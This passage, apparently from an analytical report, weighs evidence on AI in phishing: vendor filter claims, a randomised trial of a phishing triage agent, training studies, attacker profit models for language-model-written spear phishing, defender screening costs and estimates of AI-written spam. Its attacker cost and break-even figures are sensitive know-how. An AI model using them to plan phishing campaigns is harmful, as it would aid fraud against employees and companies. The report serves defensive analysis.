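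The figure also hardly changes when Google updates the filter. ITPro's *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning* reported the same 99.9% from an earlier Google announcement. In 2024, Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* credited a new language model with blocking 20% more spam. A filter that already stops 99.9% of spam can't stop 20% more of the same mail, so the 20% must refer to something else, perhaps a larger volume of spam or one part of the filter.

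Google also reported that users flagged 35% fewer scams in their inboxes during the first month of that holiday season than a year earlier. This measure is more useful because it counts messages that reached people. But Google had introduced several new models by then, and attackers may also have changed their methods. Users also report fewer scams if they become harder to recognise.

### Rival vendors with opposite results

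Vendors of business email filters publish comparisons with their competitors. Microsoft (2026) compared its Defender filter with secure email gateways, which check mail before it reaches a company's mail system. From February to April 2026, Defender missed fewer serious threats per 1,000 users than any of the other products. Proofpoint, which makes such a gateway, reports that across 696 customer assessments, a median of 27.1% of the threats it blocked had got past Microsoft.

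Microsoft and Proofpoint could both be right. Suppose 100 threats arrive and each company's filter catches 80, with 64 caught by both. Each vendor could truthfully report that the other's filter missed 16 of the 80 threats its own filter caught, or 20%. The four threats that both filters missed would appear in neither vendor's figures. Microsoft bases its benchmark on its own threat signals, and Proofpoint starts from the threats it blocked, so neither method can count the threats that the vendor's own product missed.

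Miss rates also depend on how a miss is defined. The 2026 benchmark counts a threat as missed if a gateway didn't detect it before delivery, while an earlier Microsoft benchmark also took into account whether the product removed it shortly afterwards. Late removal helps only if nobody has acted on the message yet. According to Proofpoint, Microsoft took a median of 41.7 minutes to detect threats that Proofpoint had already blocked, long enough for someone at the pump maker to open an invoice notice and type in a password.

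Add-on products used alongside Defender improve filtering by 13% on average, as Datta reports in *Microsoft Defender removes 70 per cent of malicious emails*. But in Microsoft's 2026 figures, the add-ons helped much more with promotional and bulk mail than with malicious mail. None of these comparisons tests the same filter with and without a language model, so they can't show how much of any vendor's performance comes from AI.

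### A randomised trial with security analysts

Better evidence exists for the people who sort suspicious messages that employees report. Microsoft sells a Phishing Triage Agent, which gives a verdict and a short explanation for each report. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, randomly assigned 167 outside security analysts to three groups. Each analyst classified 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported, working from screenshots and safe copies of the files:

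- 52 analysts worked without AI.
- 56 saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the emails it considered malicious at the front of the queue.
- 59 got the emails in that order but didn't know that an agent had sorted them.

The emails came from a collection of 93, including 11 malicious ones. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono invented some wrong verdicts to see how analysts would respond to mistakes. The results below compare the group that saw the verdicts with the group that had no AI.

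| Outcome | No agent | Agent that makes no mistakes | Agent with 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious emails found | 79% | 88% | 70% |
| Flagged emails that are malicious | 42% | 100% | 88% |
| F1 score | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Malicious emails found per minute, relative to no agent | 1 | 6.5 | 5.0 |

Here 80% accuracy means that the agent flags 80% of malicious emails and that 80% of the emails it flags are malicious. Both agent columns assume that analysts check only the flagged emails and the agent closes the other reports itself. In the experiment, the analysts went through all 25 emails, and Bono calculated afterwards what this policy would have achieved. The policy accounts for about four-fifths of the gain in speed. Since 88% of the reports were harmless, an agent that correctly closes them leaves only about an eighth of the queue.

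The analysts themselves weren't clearly faster. They took 50.5 minutes for the whole queue with the agent and 56.9 without it, a difference that may be due to chance. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but the times per email add up to these totals only in minutes.)

The gain therefore depends on how often the agent closes a real attack by mistake. Its perfect score is based on only 11 malicious emails, so its true detection rate could be as low as 76%. Bono notes that Microsoft's measurements on larger samples were close to 80%, which makes the last column more realistic. In that column, analysts with the agent found fewer malicious emails than analysts without it. After adjusting for experience, Bono estimates the loss at 4 percentage points, which could be due to chance, and concludes that the agent's speed does not reduce protection. But the published p-value implies an interval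 from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about 8. The trial is too small to show whether detection stays within 3 points of manual work, which was its aim.

The agent's wrong verdicts also misled analysts, who missed 46% of the malicious emails it described as harmless, compared with 17% in the group without AI. Bono argues that analysts might as well not see the emails the agent clears, since they mostly agree with it. But analysts still caught 54% of the attacks it cleared, and nobody would catch those under the proposed policy.

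The group without AI was probably a weak baseline. Its members wrongly flagged as malicious 35% of the emails that the agent had correctly cleared, perhaps because, as outsiders, they didn't know what normal mail at Microsoft looks like. A company's own analysts might make fewer mistakes, which would leave less for an agent to improve.

Bono works for Microsoft, although Microsoft (2026) attributes the results to "independent" studies in a product announcement. Microsoft also says there that the agent saves one hospital network more than 200 analyst hours a month, but gives no comparison group.

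Microsoft staff had also tested the company's broader assistant, Security Copilot. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024), participants did four tasks, including summarising an incident and choosing a response to it. Analysts new to the profession were 44% more accurate and 26% faster with the assistant, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Security Copilot is helping cyber responders be 73% more accurate*. Analysts do these tasks after a suspected intrusion, so doing them better could help contain it. The trial measured the speed and quality of answers, but not how many accounts a team recovered in time. The security vendor SpyCloud reported in its *2026 Phishing Pulse Report* (2026) that 68% of organisations surveyed took at least four hours to fix a confirmed exposure. If most of that delay comes after an analyst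 has recognised the attack, recognising it faster won't shorten the delay much.

### Does training reduce clicks?

In the trial by Ho and colleagues, 19,789 hospital employees each received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. Those who clicked saw one of four kinds of training page or, in the control group, an error message. The training pages differed in whether they were interactive and whether they discussed the email the person had just fallen for.

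Averaged over the ten emails in the trial, 13.8% of the control group clicked, compared with about 12.0% of the trained groups. The published difference of 1.7 percentage points is statistically significant but small compared with the differences between emails. A notice about an Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while one about vacation policy drew clicks from 30.8%. An attacker can therefore raise the click rate by choosing a better pretext far more than the training lowered it. Ho and colleagues also found no relationship between clicking and how recently someone had completed the hospital's annual security course.

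One reason for the small effect is that few people read the material. Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who completed an interactive session had about 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who hadn't. The training may have worked, or more careful people may be more likely to finish it.

Employees get training only after they click on a simulated phishing email, so organisations can't work out its effect from their ordinary records. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) studied 192,840 simulated emails that a university sent to 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. Of those who clicked on one email and saw the training page, 20% clicked on the next, compared with 9% of those who hadn't clicked. Most of this gap reflects lasting differences between people. But Hydari and colleagues estimate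 that the click and the page together raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, perhaps because a mistake without consequences makes people bolder. Everyone who clicked saw a page, so the data can't separate the effect of the page from that of the click. Pages that urged people to report suspicious mail did better than those that didn't.

### Counting passwords and reports

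Pistachio, which sells phishing simulations, sent 2,473,158 of them to 1,288 organisations in a year. The findings in Pistachio's *A Year of Phishing Behaviour in SMB and Mid-Market Organisations* come from 648 of these organisations, with 123,692 users. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way* that the analysis of how behaviour changed over time covers only 354,962 simulations.

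The company argues that a falling click rate may only mean that employees have learned to recognise the templates, so organisations should also count leaked credentials and reports. In its data, clicks fell by 27% and credential leaks by 41% between the sixth month, when clicks peaked, and the twelfth. The share of clickers who gave up credentials therefore fell by about a fifth, which click counts alone would not have shown.

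But the data don't show that the programme caused the improvement. There was no untrained group, and the employees in the later stages weren't all the same people as in the earlier ones. Measuring from the peak also makes any decline look larger. Employees received 20% fewer simulations at the twelve-month stage than at the six-month stage, an average of 2.8 compared with 3.5. If the rates count people rather than emails, that alone could explain much of the fall in clicks, as well as the 19% fall in reports.

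Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) point out in *Phishing in Organizations* that some employees may type in made-up passwords. Their partner company didn't check whether passwords were valid, for data protection reasons, so its count of submitted credentials could be too high.

One employee's report can protect everyone else who received the same email, so reporting works much better against generic phishing than against spear phishing. In the university data from Hydari and colleagues, employees reported 5.6% of simulated phishing emails. At that rate, if employees decide independently, an email sent to 100 of them has a 99.7% chance of being reported at least once, compared with 5.6% for an email sent to only one. Security teams can also search other inboxes for copies of a generic email, but spear-phishing emails may have no text in common. A high reporting rate in simulations that send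 everyone the same template may therefore overstate the protection against spear phishing.

### AI-written training and live warnings

None of these training studies tested whether AI-written material works better. *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026) came closest, with a pilot comparing an adaptive training game called CyberGLA with a commercial product from Mimecast. Quiz accuracy rose by 20–25% in the CyberGLA group and only modestly in the Mimecast group. But just 18 people at an academic institution used the game, and a quiz doesn't measure how they would handle real email. Francia and colleagues propose comparing job-specific training with generic training, and suggest that language models could write the examples.

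In the hospital results, pages about the employee's own mistake did no better on average than generic ones, which is a reason not to expect too much from tailoring. Language models could produce tailored pages more cheaply, but companies would still have to get employees to read them.

A live warning avoids that problem because it appears before the click. Lain and colleagues found warnings on suspicious emails effective, but the company placed them only on its own simulated phishing, so the experiment involved no AI detector and no false alarms. An AI detector would also flag some legitimate mail, and employees who often see false warnings may start to ignore warnings altogether. Measuring this effect would require a trial that randomly shows or hides the AI's warnings on real incoming mail, and no such trial appears to have been published.

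### Controls that work after the click

Czybik and colleagues conclude that technical controls are the most reliable protection, because some recipients will always click. Phishing-resistant login, which CISA recommends, is the clearest example. When an employee registers a security key or passkey, the device creates a secret tied to the real site's web address. At each login, the site sends a random challenge and the device signs it with that secret. A fake page has a different address, so the device won't produce a signature that the real site accepts. The employee also has no code to give away.

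This protection doesn't depend on anyone noticing the deception, so it works equally well against a clumsy email and a perfect one. In the earlier example, doubling the click rate raised compromises from 15 to 30. If the company then required phishing-resistant login on 80% of its accounts, and attackers got nothing from those, compromises would fall to six. Doubling the click rate again would bring them to 12, still below the original 15. All of these compromises would come from the remaining 20% of accounts, which is why partial adoption matters. Sataua (2026), in *‘The gap was not the awareness’*, cites a survey in which nearly one in four security professionals said that even ordinary multi-factor login was optional at their company.

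The control can't stop an employee from paying a false invoice or opening a malicious file. SpyCloud's *Phishing attacks surge as employee data is exposed* describes attacks that trick people into granting access through a genuine sign-in process. This access can survive a password reset, so the security team also has to cancel active sessions. Limiting what each account can reach, as Czybik and colleagues also recommend, reduces the damage in all these cases.

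### The missing trial

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned an AI defence to some companies or mailboxes and then compared how often those with and without it were compromised. It is therefore unclear how much the measured improvements protect companies. A filter could catch thousands more phishing emails without preventing any compromises if nobody would have fallen for them. An AI agent could save an analyst hours every day and still let one more intruder stay in the network.

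Large mail providers are best placed to run such a trial, because they could switch on a new model for a random half of their business customers. They would have to look for compromises the same way in both halves. If the new model also helped to find hijacked accounts, the protected customers could appear to have more compromises because the provider found more of them.

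## What attackers and defenders pay

Automation changes both the cost of phishing and how well it works. An attacker who needs a minute per message instead of half an hour can profit from click rates that would once have been too low. For a company, having a model read every incoming email is worth the money only if the fees and staff time cost less than the losses it prevents.

### The attacker's profit per email

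Heiding and colleagues estimated what a criminal would have earned from each of the four kinds of email in their 101-person experiment. Their model is simple:

**profit per email = click rate × conversion rate × payoff − working time × hourly wage − fees**

The payoff is $136 per successful attack, an average from industry estimates. The conversion rate counts only clicks that bring in money. The wage is what the attacker could have earned in an ordinary job, so a profit of zero means phishing pays as well as that job. The team used the US average of $34.55 an hour and a global average of $2.25. Web domains cost one cent per email, and language models add another four cents in the automated groups.

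At the middle of three assumed conversion rates, 2.35%, an automated email brings in 0.538 × 0.0235 × $136 = $1.72. Subtracting five cents in fees and four cents for one minute of work at the global wage leaves $1.63. An expert's email brings in $1.73, but half an hour of work costs $1.13, leaving $0.60. Automated emails therefore earn 2.7 times as much per recipient. The published comparison is per hour and shows a much larger gap, because an attacker can send 60 automated emails in an hour but only two written by hand.

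| Email | Minutes charged | Profit per hour, low conversion (0.6%) | Middle (2.35%) | High (7.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control (adapted spam) | 15 | −$1.9 | −$0.8 | $2.7 |
| Human experts | 30 | −$1.4 | $1.2 | $9.4 |
| Fully automated | 1 | $21.1 | $98.0 | $341.9 |
| Automated with human edits | 4.4 | $7.7 | $39.7 | $141.1 |

These figures use the global wage. At the US wage and the middle conversion rate, the expert would earn $31 an hour less than in an ordinary job, while the fully automated attacker would still earn $66 more.

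The hourly figure of $98 for full automation assumes a minute of work that the tool doesn't need. Heiding and colleagues describe full automation as removing all manual time. Assuming ten seconds instead of a minute would raise the figure to about $600. Profit per recipient is a steadier measure because it hardly changes with this assumption.

The paper's best-known economic claim is that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable in large campaigns, but the paper doesn't include the calculation. The table's hourly figures give a ratio of about 82 at the middle conversion rate and 36 at the high one. The ratios per recipient are 2.7 and 1.2.

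The team estimates that building the tool costs another $16,120, for 260 hours of work at $62 an hour, the average wage of a machine learning engineer. An attacker who earns $1.63 per recipient recovers this after 9,878 recipients. The break-even point is 2,832 recipients at the high conversion rate and 45,860 at the low one.

Heiding and colleagues also conclude, contrary to their own figures, that for groups of around 5,000 people, automated phishing is more profitable than expert phishing at all three conversion rates. With 5,000 recipients and the middle rate, the expert would make about $3,000 and the automated attacker would lose about $8,000. At that rate, automated phishing becomes more profitable only at about 15,600 recipients. But the expert would need 2,500 hours to write 5,000 emails, so few people working alone could earn that profit.

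The development cost is probably too high for the attacker in this example, because it is based on a programmer earning $62 an hour, while the phisher earns $2.25. If both earned $2.25, the tool would cost $585 and pay for itself after about 360 recipients. A capable programmer earns more than the global average, so a realistic cost is probably somewhere in between. The attacker also pays this cost only once and can reuse the tool in later campaigns.

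### One email for twenty-five people

A more serious problem with the expert comparison is that the model includes 30 minutes of work for each expert email, although the experts wrote one email and sent it to their whole group. That is close to the 34 minutes that two of the researchers took, on average, to research a single target and write to them by hand. They timed this on four targets and didn't send those emails to the volunteers. The model therefore combines the time needed for a personalised email with the click rate of a shared one.

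Half an hour spread over 25 recipients is 1.2 minutes each. The expert's profit at the middle conversion rate then rises from $1.2 to about $84 an hour, close to the $98 for full automation. With 30 or more recipients and the same click rate, the expert would earn more per hour than the automated attacker.

The same correction applies to the control group, where the model counts 15 minutes of work for every copy of a single adapted spam message. Spreading those 15 minutes over the 26 recipients turns a loss of $0.8 an hour into a profit of about $35. The profit is also more believable, because it would be hard to explain why so many people do ordinary phishing if it paid less than a job at the global average wage.

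Heiding and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They point out that their shared email worked because everyone in the group was a student or researcher, and that an invitation to a research project would probably fail in a company or a mixed group. An attacker would have to write a new email for each kind of recipient, which takes time.

One email can't suit everyone. At Braunschweig, the human-written generic email had less than half the click rate of the models' personalised ones. But an attacker can write one email per department. Ten such emails would take five hours and could cover a company of several hundred people. The profit would depend on how quickly the click rate falls as the group gets larger and more varied, which no published experiment appears to have measured.

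### Three cents or seven minutes

In Czybik and colleagues' Braunschweig experiment, web searches for 4,010 people cost $20. The models then ran for about 50 hours on one graphics processor, which would cost about $100 to rent. Each email therefore cost just under three cents and took about 45 seconds of computing.

Czybik and colleagues describe this as nearly nine times faster than their expert, who took seven minutes. That understates the difference, because the computer runs unattended and an attacker can rent several at once. Seven minutes of work costs 26 cents at the global average wage and about $4 at the US wage.

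The table applies Heiding's formula to both experiments to make them easier to compare. It uses the middle conversion rate, the $136 payoff and the global wage. For the Braunschweig experiment, it also adds one cent per email for domains.

| Email | Click rate | Cost per recipient | Profit per recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heiding and colleagues** | | | |
| Expert, charged separately for each person | 54% | $1.14 | $0.60 |
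| Expert, one email for 25 people | 54% | $0.06 | $1.68 |
| Fully automated | 54% | $0.09 | $1.63 |
| **Czybik and colleagues** | | | |
| Expert, seven minutes per person | 24.2% | $0.27 | $0.50 |
| Small models | 10.4% | $0.04 | $0.29 |
| Generic, by people | 4.9% | $0.01 | $0.15 |

At Braunschweig, the expert's emails would have earned the most per recipient, even after subtracting the cost of the expert's time. If sent to the 3,177 people who received the models' emails, they would have netted about $1,600, compared with about $930 for the models' emails and about $470 for the generic email.

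An attacker who can't spare the expert's 370 hours earns about 14 cents more per recipient with the models' emails than with the generic email. A tool that cost $16,120 would therefore pay for itself only after about 112,000 recipients, and a $585 tool after about 4,100. Czybik and colleagues don't estimate the cost of their development time, but they describe the process as straightforward to build from freely available software.

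The payoff matters just as much. Heiding and colleagues used $136 as the payoff from typical consumer fraud, and say that attacks on companies can bring in $10,000 or more. At $10,000, the more expensive tool would pay for itself after about 1,300 recipients. Automated spear phishing is therefore a much better investment for criminals who can exploit a company's mailbox than for those who steal small sums from individuals.

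### What happens after the click, and before it

The conversion rate is the weakest number in the model. Heiding and colleagues found no credible data on criminals' conversion rates, so they used rates from online marketing. The middle rate is the median across industries, the low one comes from real estate, and the high one comes from food and drink. They acknowledge that the true rate could be higher, because people who fall for the email may also fall for the next step, or lower, because some people notice the deception after clicking.

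In the exercises at the American university, 5% to 45% of the people who clicked went on to enter data. If one stolen password in ten led to money, the conversion rate would be 0.5% to 4.5%, which largely overlaps with the marketing range. This is only a rough check, because the one in ten is a guess and real attackers may do much better or worse.

The model also uses the same conversion rate for every kind of email, although one of the two supervisor emails in those exercises had about twice the rate of the other.

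The profit estimates also leave out the time attackers spend working after the click, as Heiding and colleagues note. If turning each successful attack into money took two hours, the automated attacker's profit at the middle conversion rate would fall from $98 to about $38 an hour. The expert's profit would barely change, because writing the emails already takes nearly all of the expert's time. Once a model writes the emails, the remaining human work limits the attacker's earnings, so a model that also automated that work could raise profits a lot without improving the emails.

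The formula also assumes that every message arrives. An expert who spends half an hour on each email loses money at the middle conversion rate once a filter stops just over a third of them. The automated attacker in Heiding's model remains profitable until the filter stops about 95%, or about 88% with the lower click rate from Braunschweig. So automation lets attackers stay profitable against much better filters, even if it doesn't make any single email more convincing.

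These limits depend on the payoff. If a successful attack brought in $1,360 instead of $136, the filter would have to stop more than 99% of the automated emails to make them unprofitable.

### The cost of screening every email

An attacker pays only for the phishing emails, but a defender has to screen legitimate mail as well. Heiding and colleagues estimate that screening 1,000 emails with a language model costs $3.36 to $8.94 at 2025 prices. If 1% of the mail is phishing, the defender pays 34 to 89 cents for each phishing email that arrives, while the attacker pays three or four cents to have a model write it.

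The team then asked how common phishing must be before screening pays for itself. Their break-even share is the share of all mail that must be phishing for the prevented losses to equal the fee:

**break-even share = fee per email ÷ (detection rate × click rate × conversion rate × loss per successful attack)**

| Model | Cost of 1,000 emails | Published break-even share | With the click rate included |
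|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $3.36 | 0.69% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus | $8.94 | 1.12% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $4.17 | 2.56% | 4.8% |

Both columns of shares use the low conversion rate of 0.6%. The formula includes the click rate, but it produces the published results only if everyone who receives a phishing email clicks. Using the 54% click rate from the experiment nearly doubles the results.

Heiding and colleagues conclude that screening may already pay for itself in some circumstances, because roughly 1% of email is phishing. After the correction, none of the three models would pay for itself at the low conversion rate. At the middle rate, the share of email that must be phishing for screening to break even falls to between 0.3% and 1.2%, depending on the model, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus would pay for themselves.

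The ranking of the models means little because it relies on detection rates from the team's 2024 tests of older models. The published shares imply rates of about 60% for GPT-5, 20% for Gemini and 98% for Claude. Gemini 3 Pro therefore looks expensive mainly because an earlier Gemini model did poorly in those tests.

### Adding false alarms and larger losses

The calculation leaves out false alarms, which can matter a great deal. In a hypothetical example, a company receives 1,000 emails, ten of them phishing, and screens them all with a model that has a 97% detection rate and the same price as GPT-5. With a click rate of 54%, a conversion rate of 0.6% and a loss of $136 per successful attack, the screening prevents $4.27 in expected losses for a fee of $3.36. The company gains 91 cents, so it would lose money if false alarms cost it more than that in total.

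Suppose each false alarm costs $5, roughly four minutes of a security professional's time. A false alarm rate of 0.1% means about one false alarm per 1,000 emails, which costs $4.95 and turns the small gain into a loss of about $4.

But the calculation is also biased in the opposite direction, because it assumes that a company loses only what the attacker gains and leaves out the cost of cleaning up. The next table shows how large the loss per successful attack must be for screening to be worth its cost in the same example.

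| False alarm rate | Loss per successful attack at which screening breaks even |
|---|---|
| 0% | $107 |
| 0.1% | $264 |
| 1% | about $1,700 |
| 15% | about $24,000 |

At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, screening pays even if the company loses only twice what the attacker gains. A single redirected payment at the pump maker could easily exceed the amounts in the first three rows. At a false alarm rate of 15%, screening would pay only for companies where a typical successful attack is very expensive. The laboratory test of Claude included too few legitimate emails to tell these rates apart, so it can't show whether screening is worth the money.

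These amounts assume that the company has no other filter. If an existing filter already removes nine out of ten phishing emails, the model prevents a tenth as many losses for almost the same cost. Screening at a 0.1% false alarm rate would then break even at a loss of about $2,700 instead of $264. The 54% click rate also comes from volunteers. If a company's employees click on only 10% of phishing emails, losses would need to be more than five times as large for screening to break even.

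Cheaper models would save the company in this example little once false alarms are common. At a 1% false alarm rate, it spends about $50 on false alarms and $3.36 on the model. Halving the false alarm rate would save it about $25, far more than making the model free.

### How much analyst time does phishing take?

The most detailed recent figures on staff costs come from Osterman Research's *The (Higher) Business Cost of Phishing* (2026). IRONSCALES, which sells AI email security, commissioned the report. It compares a survey from autumn 2025 with one Osterman published in October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release.

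| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to deal with one phishing email | 27.5 | 23.2 |
| Labour cost per phishing email | $31.32 | $27.51 |
| Share of working hours spent on phishing | 33.5% | 36.5% |
| Annual labour cost per professional | $45,726 | $51,948 |

Osterman Research concludes that AI made defenders faster but helped attackers more. In Channel Insider's *AI Phishing Raises Costs Despite Faster Response*, the firm's principal analyst, Michael Sampson, calls the two surveys a "natural experiment". A natural experiment needs a comparison group unaffected by the change, and these surveys have none. Salaries, security products and the amount of mail also changed over the same three years, and the two surveys may have covered different employers.

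The samples are also small and not directly comparable. Paubox's *phishing costs less per message but more overall* reports that 252 people took part in the first survey. The second had 128, all at US organisations with 1,000 to 5,000 employees. The share of working hours rose by three percentage points between the surveys, which chance alone could easily produce if individual answers typically differed from the average by 20 points.

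Respondents estimated how long it takes to deal with a phishing email by choosing a range, such as 16–30 minutes, and no one timed the work. Of the 128 respondents, 124 were managers or team leaders, who may handle few of the emails themselves. About a third of the 13.6% rise in annual labour cost reflects higher pay rather than more time spent on phishing.

The report attributes the extra hours to a growing number of incidents, but gives no count of them. If professionals spent all their phishing hours on individual emails, the figures would imply about 1,460 emails per person in 2022 and 1,890 in 2025, an increase of 29%. Attackers could have caused that increase with or without language models.

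The $27.51 also covers only phishing that the security team has to handle, from discovery to removal. Multiplying it by all the phishing a company receives would make the total far too high, because filters remove most of it automatically.

In Microsoft's triage trial, analysts without AI took about 2.3 minutes to classify each reported email. If the 23-minute estimate for the whole process is realistic, classification takes up only about a tenth of that time. The rest is presumably spent on tasks such as finding other copies, checking who clicked and resetting passwords. An AI agent that only classifies reports would then save much less time than its speed would suggest, unless it also spares analysts the follow-up work on false reports.

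### Independent evidence on workload

Independent researchers have studied the workload, but most haven't estimated its cost. For *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun gave more than 14,000 employees of one company a button for reporting suspicious emails and followed them for 15 months. The employees reported thousands of emails, which revealed hundreds of new phishing campaigns. A simple process that combined automated and manual analysis kept the workload low, even at a company of this size. This is hard to reconcile with the survey's figure that security staff spend more than a third of their time on phishing, although that figure also includes work other than handling reports.

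Althobaiti, Jenkins and Vaniea (2021), in *A Case Study of Phishing Incident Response in an Educational Organization*, found a much heavier burden at a large British university. They observed help desk staff and interviewed the teams responsible for filters and firewalls. Reports from sudden large campaigns overwhelmed the help desk and delayed the response. Several teams had to cooperate because each had access to only some of the systems.

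These findings can both be true. The company had a process designed to handle many reports, while the university relied on people passing them from team to team. The vendor's survey also measures average hours per month, which can obscure a few days when a help desk can't keep up, and those days may matter most for containing an attack.

Both studies predate ChatGPT, and model-written spear phishing could increase or reduce security teams' workload. It may produce fewer reports, but a team may have to investigate each one as a separate incident. Even with ordinary campaigns, Althobaiti and colleagues found that teams sometimes blocked one version of an email and missed slightly different ones because they had seen only one example.

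### Which side can adopt AI faster?

Heiding and colleagues argue that attackers have the advantage in the near term. A criminal can start using a new model immediately, while a company may first need new infrastructure, policy changes and its employees' trust. Attackers can also test many versions of an email and quickly see which ones work. Czybik and colleagues likewise expect that criminals could easily add automated personalisation to their existing systems.

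These arguments are plausible, but neither team measured adoption. Heiding's estimate of 260 hours gives some idea of the effort an attacker would need. A full-time programmer could build such a tool in six or seven weeks, and others could then buy or copy it.

Defenders don't look uniformly slow either. Osterman Research reports that nine in ten organisations in an earlier survey had added an AI-powered email security product to their provider's own protection by August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release. But this figure again comes from a vendor's report, and "AI-powered" may include the machine learning that mail filters used long before language models.

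Defenders also have the advantage that a large mail provider can improve its filter for millions of users at once. Company bureaucracy doesn't delay these improvements because the companies don't have to do anything. Attackers have no central provider that can upgrade all of them at once, although popular criminal tools may come close.

Mistakes cost defenders more than they cost attackers. An attacker whose new model writes bad phishing emails loses a few dollars and tries another model. A company loses business if its new filter blocks customers' orders, so it has good reason to test the filter for weeks before relying on it. Attackers also see within hours whether people are clicking, while a company may not learn about a missed attack until money disappears.

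How quickly defenders can respond depends on the defence. A provider can update a mail filter in days, and a security team can test an AI agent on old phishing reports before letting it close new ones. Phishing-resistant login takes longer because every employee has to register a device and older software may not support it.

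## What is seen in real attacks

Records of real attacks can show how widely criminals have adopted language models. They are much less useful for judging whether the models helped, because nobody can observe the same attack carried out without a model. The records are also incomplete, because mail companies, model providers and the police each see a different part of an attack.

### Estimating who wrote an email

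The best estimate of adoption comes from researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda, whose study appeared at the 2025 Internet Measurement Conference. The team analysed hundreds of thousands of unsolicited and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025, all detected by Barracuda, according to the company's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025).

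The emails came with no record of who or what wrote them, so the team used their dates. Because people wrote almost all malicious email before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, an AI-text detector that flags an email from before then is almost certainly wrong. The share of these earlier emails it flags shows how often it mistakes human writing for AI writing. The team also tested its detectors on emails it had generated with several models.

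The logic can be written as an equation:

**share flagged = m × c + (1 − m) × f**

Here m is the share of emails that models wrote, c is the share of those that the detector flags, and f is the share of human-written emails it wrongly flags. Suppose a detector flags 2% of emails from before ChatGPT and 16% of recent ones. If it flags every model-written email, models wrote about 14% of the recent ones. This is a minimum, because the share is higher if the detector misses some. If it flags only 70% of model-written emails, models wrote about 21% of the recent ones.

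All three detectors the team tried showed a steady rise in model-written email after ChatGPT's release. Using the most precise one, the team estimated that by April 2025 models were writing at least 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise attacks. Barracuda gives no separate figure for emails that lead to a fake login page, so neither number is the share of all phishing that models write. Both shares were still rising, so they are probably higher now.

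The method assumes that human attackers still write as they did in 2022. If they now write more formally, perhaps because they use better grammar checkers, the detector will wrongly flag more of their emails. An error of a few percentage points would matter for the 14% figure, though hardly for the spam figure.

The data also include only emails that Barracuda caught. Suppose models write 20% of business email compromise attacks, and the filter catches 90% of the human-written ones but only 60% of the model-written ones. Models would then have written 14% of the caught emails, and the study would understate their use. If model-written emails were easier to catch than human-written ones, the study would overstate model use.

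The study is also limited because it counts emails rather than attackers. Some of the model-written spam was reworded versions of the same message, so a few prolific senders could account for much of the 51%.

### Better wording, same tactics

Model-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical mistakes than human-written ones, but they conveyed about the same sense of urgency. The study's lead author told Columbia Engineering that attackers mainly use AI to improve their emails rather than to change their strategies. This fits the slower adoption in business email compromise, where choosing the right person and moment may matter more than good grammar.

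Barracuda suggests that better writing probably helps emails get past filters and convince recipients. This is plausible, but the study measured attackers' adoption of language models rather than how much the models helped them. It examined only detected emails, so it can't show how many others got through, and it didn't record clicks or payments.

CybersecAsia reports that the researchers also acknowledge they can see an email's content but not how someone produced it. A person may have drafted the email and asked a model to correct the English, or a model may have researched the target and written everything. These uses save an attacker very different amounts of work, and the text alone may not show which happened.

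### Vendor estimates above 80%

KnowBe4, which sells security training and email protection, publishes much higher figures. According to its *Phishing Threat Trends Report* (2025), 82.6% of phishing emails between September 2024 and February 2025 used AI. Its *Phishing Threat Trends Report* (2026) describes 85.8% of phishing attacks over the previous six months as "AI driven".

These figures don't necessarily contradict Barracuda's, because the companies examined different emails and may have counted different things. In a press release, KnowBe4 describes the 82.6% as emails that showed "some use of AI", which could include an AI-generated image or attachment as well as text. KnowBe4 doesn't explain alongside these figures how it recognises AI use or how often it is wrong. Barracuda's estimate is easier to trust because the emails from before ChatGPT provide a check on its mistakes.

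KnowBe4's figures for 2024 also vary between publications. The 2025 report found AI use in 73.8% of phishing emails from 2024, while The Register's *Most phishing now uses AI, says KnowBe4* (2026) puts the company's figure for that year at 80%. A change in method could explain the difference, but if so, it might also account for part of the rise to 86%.

The 2025 report is more clearly inconsistent about polymorphic phishing, in which attackers send many emails that differ only slightly. The text gives 76.4% as the share of 2024 phishing attacks with polymorphic features, but the monthly chart never rises above 74.3% and averages 57%, close to the 56.9% that KnowBe4 reported a year later for 2024. KnowBe4 closely links this kind of phishing to AI, but some of its examples are subject lines with random characters added, which ordinary software can produce.

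Vendors have also linked AI to the volume of phishing. American Banker's *Fraudsters have a new use for generative AI* reported that one email security company had seen a 12-fold increase in phishing emails since ChatGPT's release. A vendor's count can grow because attackers send more phishing emails, or because the vendor gains customers or improves its detector.

Counts from the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG) show no such surge in recent years. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report* (2026) recorded 425,808 attacks in June 2026, the highest monthly total since April 2023 but 29% below that month's 597,789. APWG (2025) counted an average of about 335,000 a month in the first quarter of 2025, much lower than in April 2023, although attackers' use of models had grown in the meantime.

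APWG's attack counts don't rule out a large increase in phishing emails, because they count phishing websites, and an attacker can send any number of emails that link to one site. The counts also depend on what people manage to report, and APWG warns that some mail systems stop users from forwarding phishing emails to it. The number of email campaigns reported to APWG fell from 81,710 in the third quarter of 2025 to 35,583 in the first quarter of 2026, then rose to 83,951 in the second quarter. Attackers are unlikely to have changed their activity that much so quickly.

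### What model providers can see

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft can study misuse by looking at what attackers ask their models to do. This can reveal tasks that leave no trace in an email, such as researching a target or translating a victim's reply.

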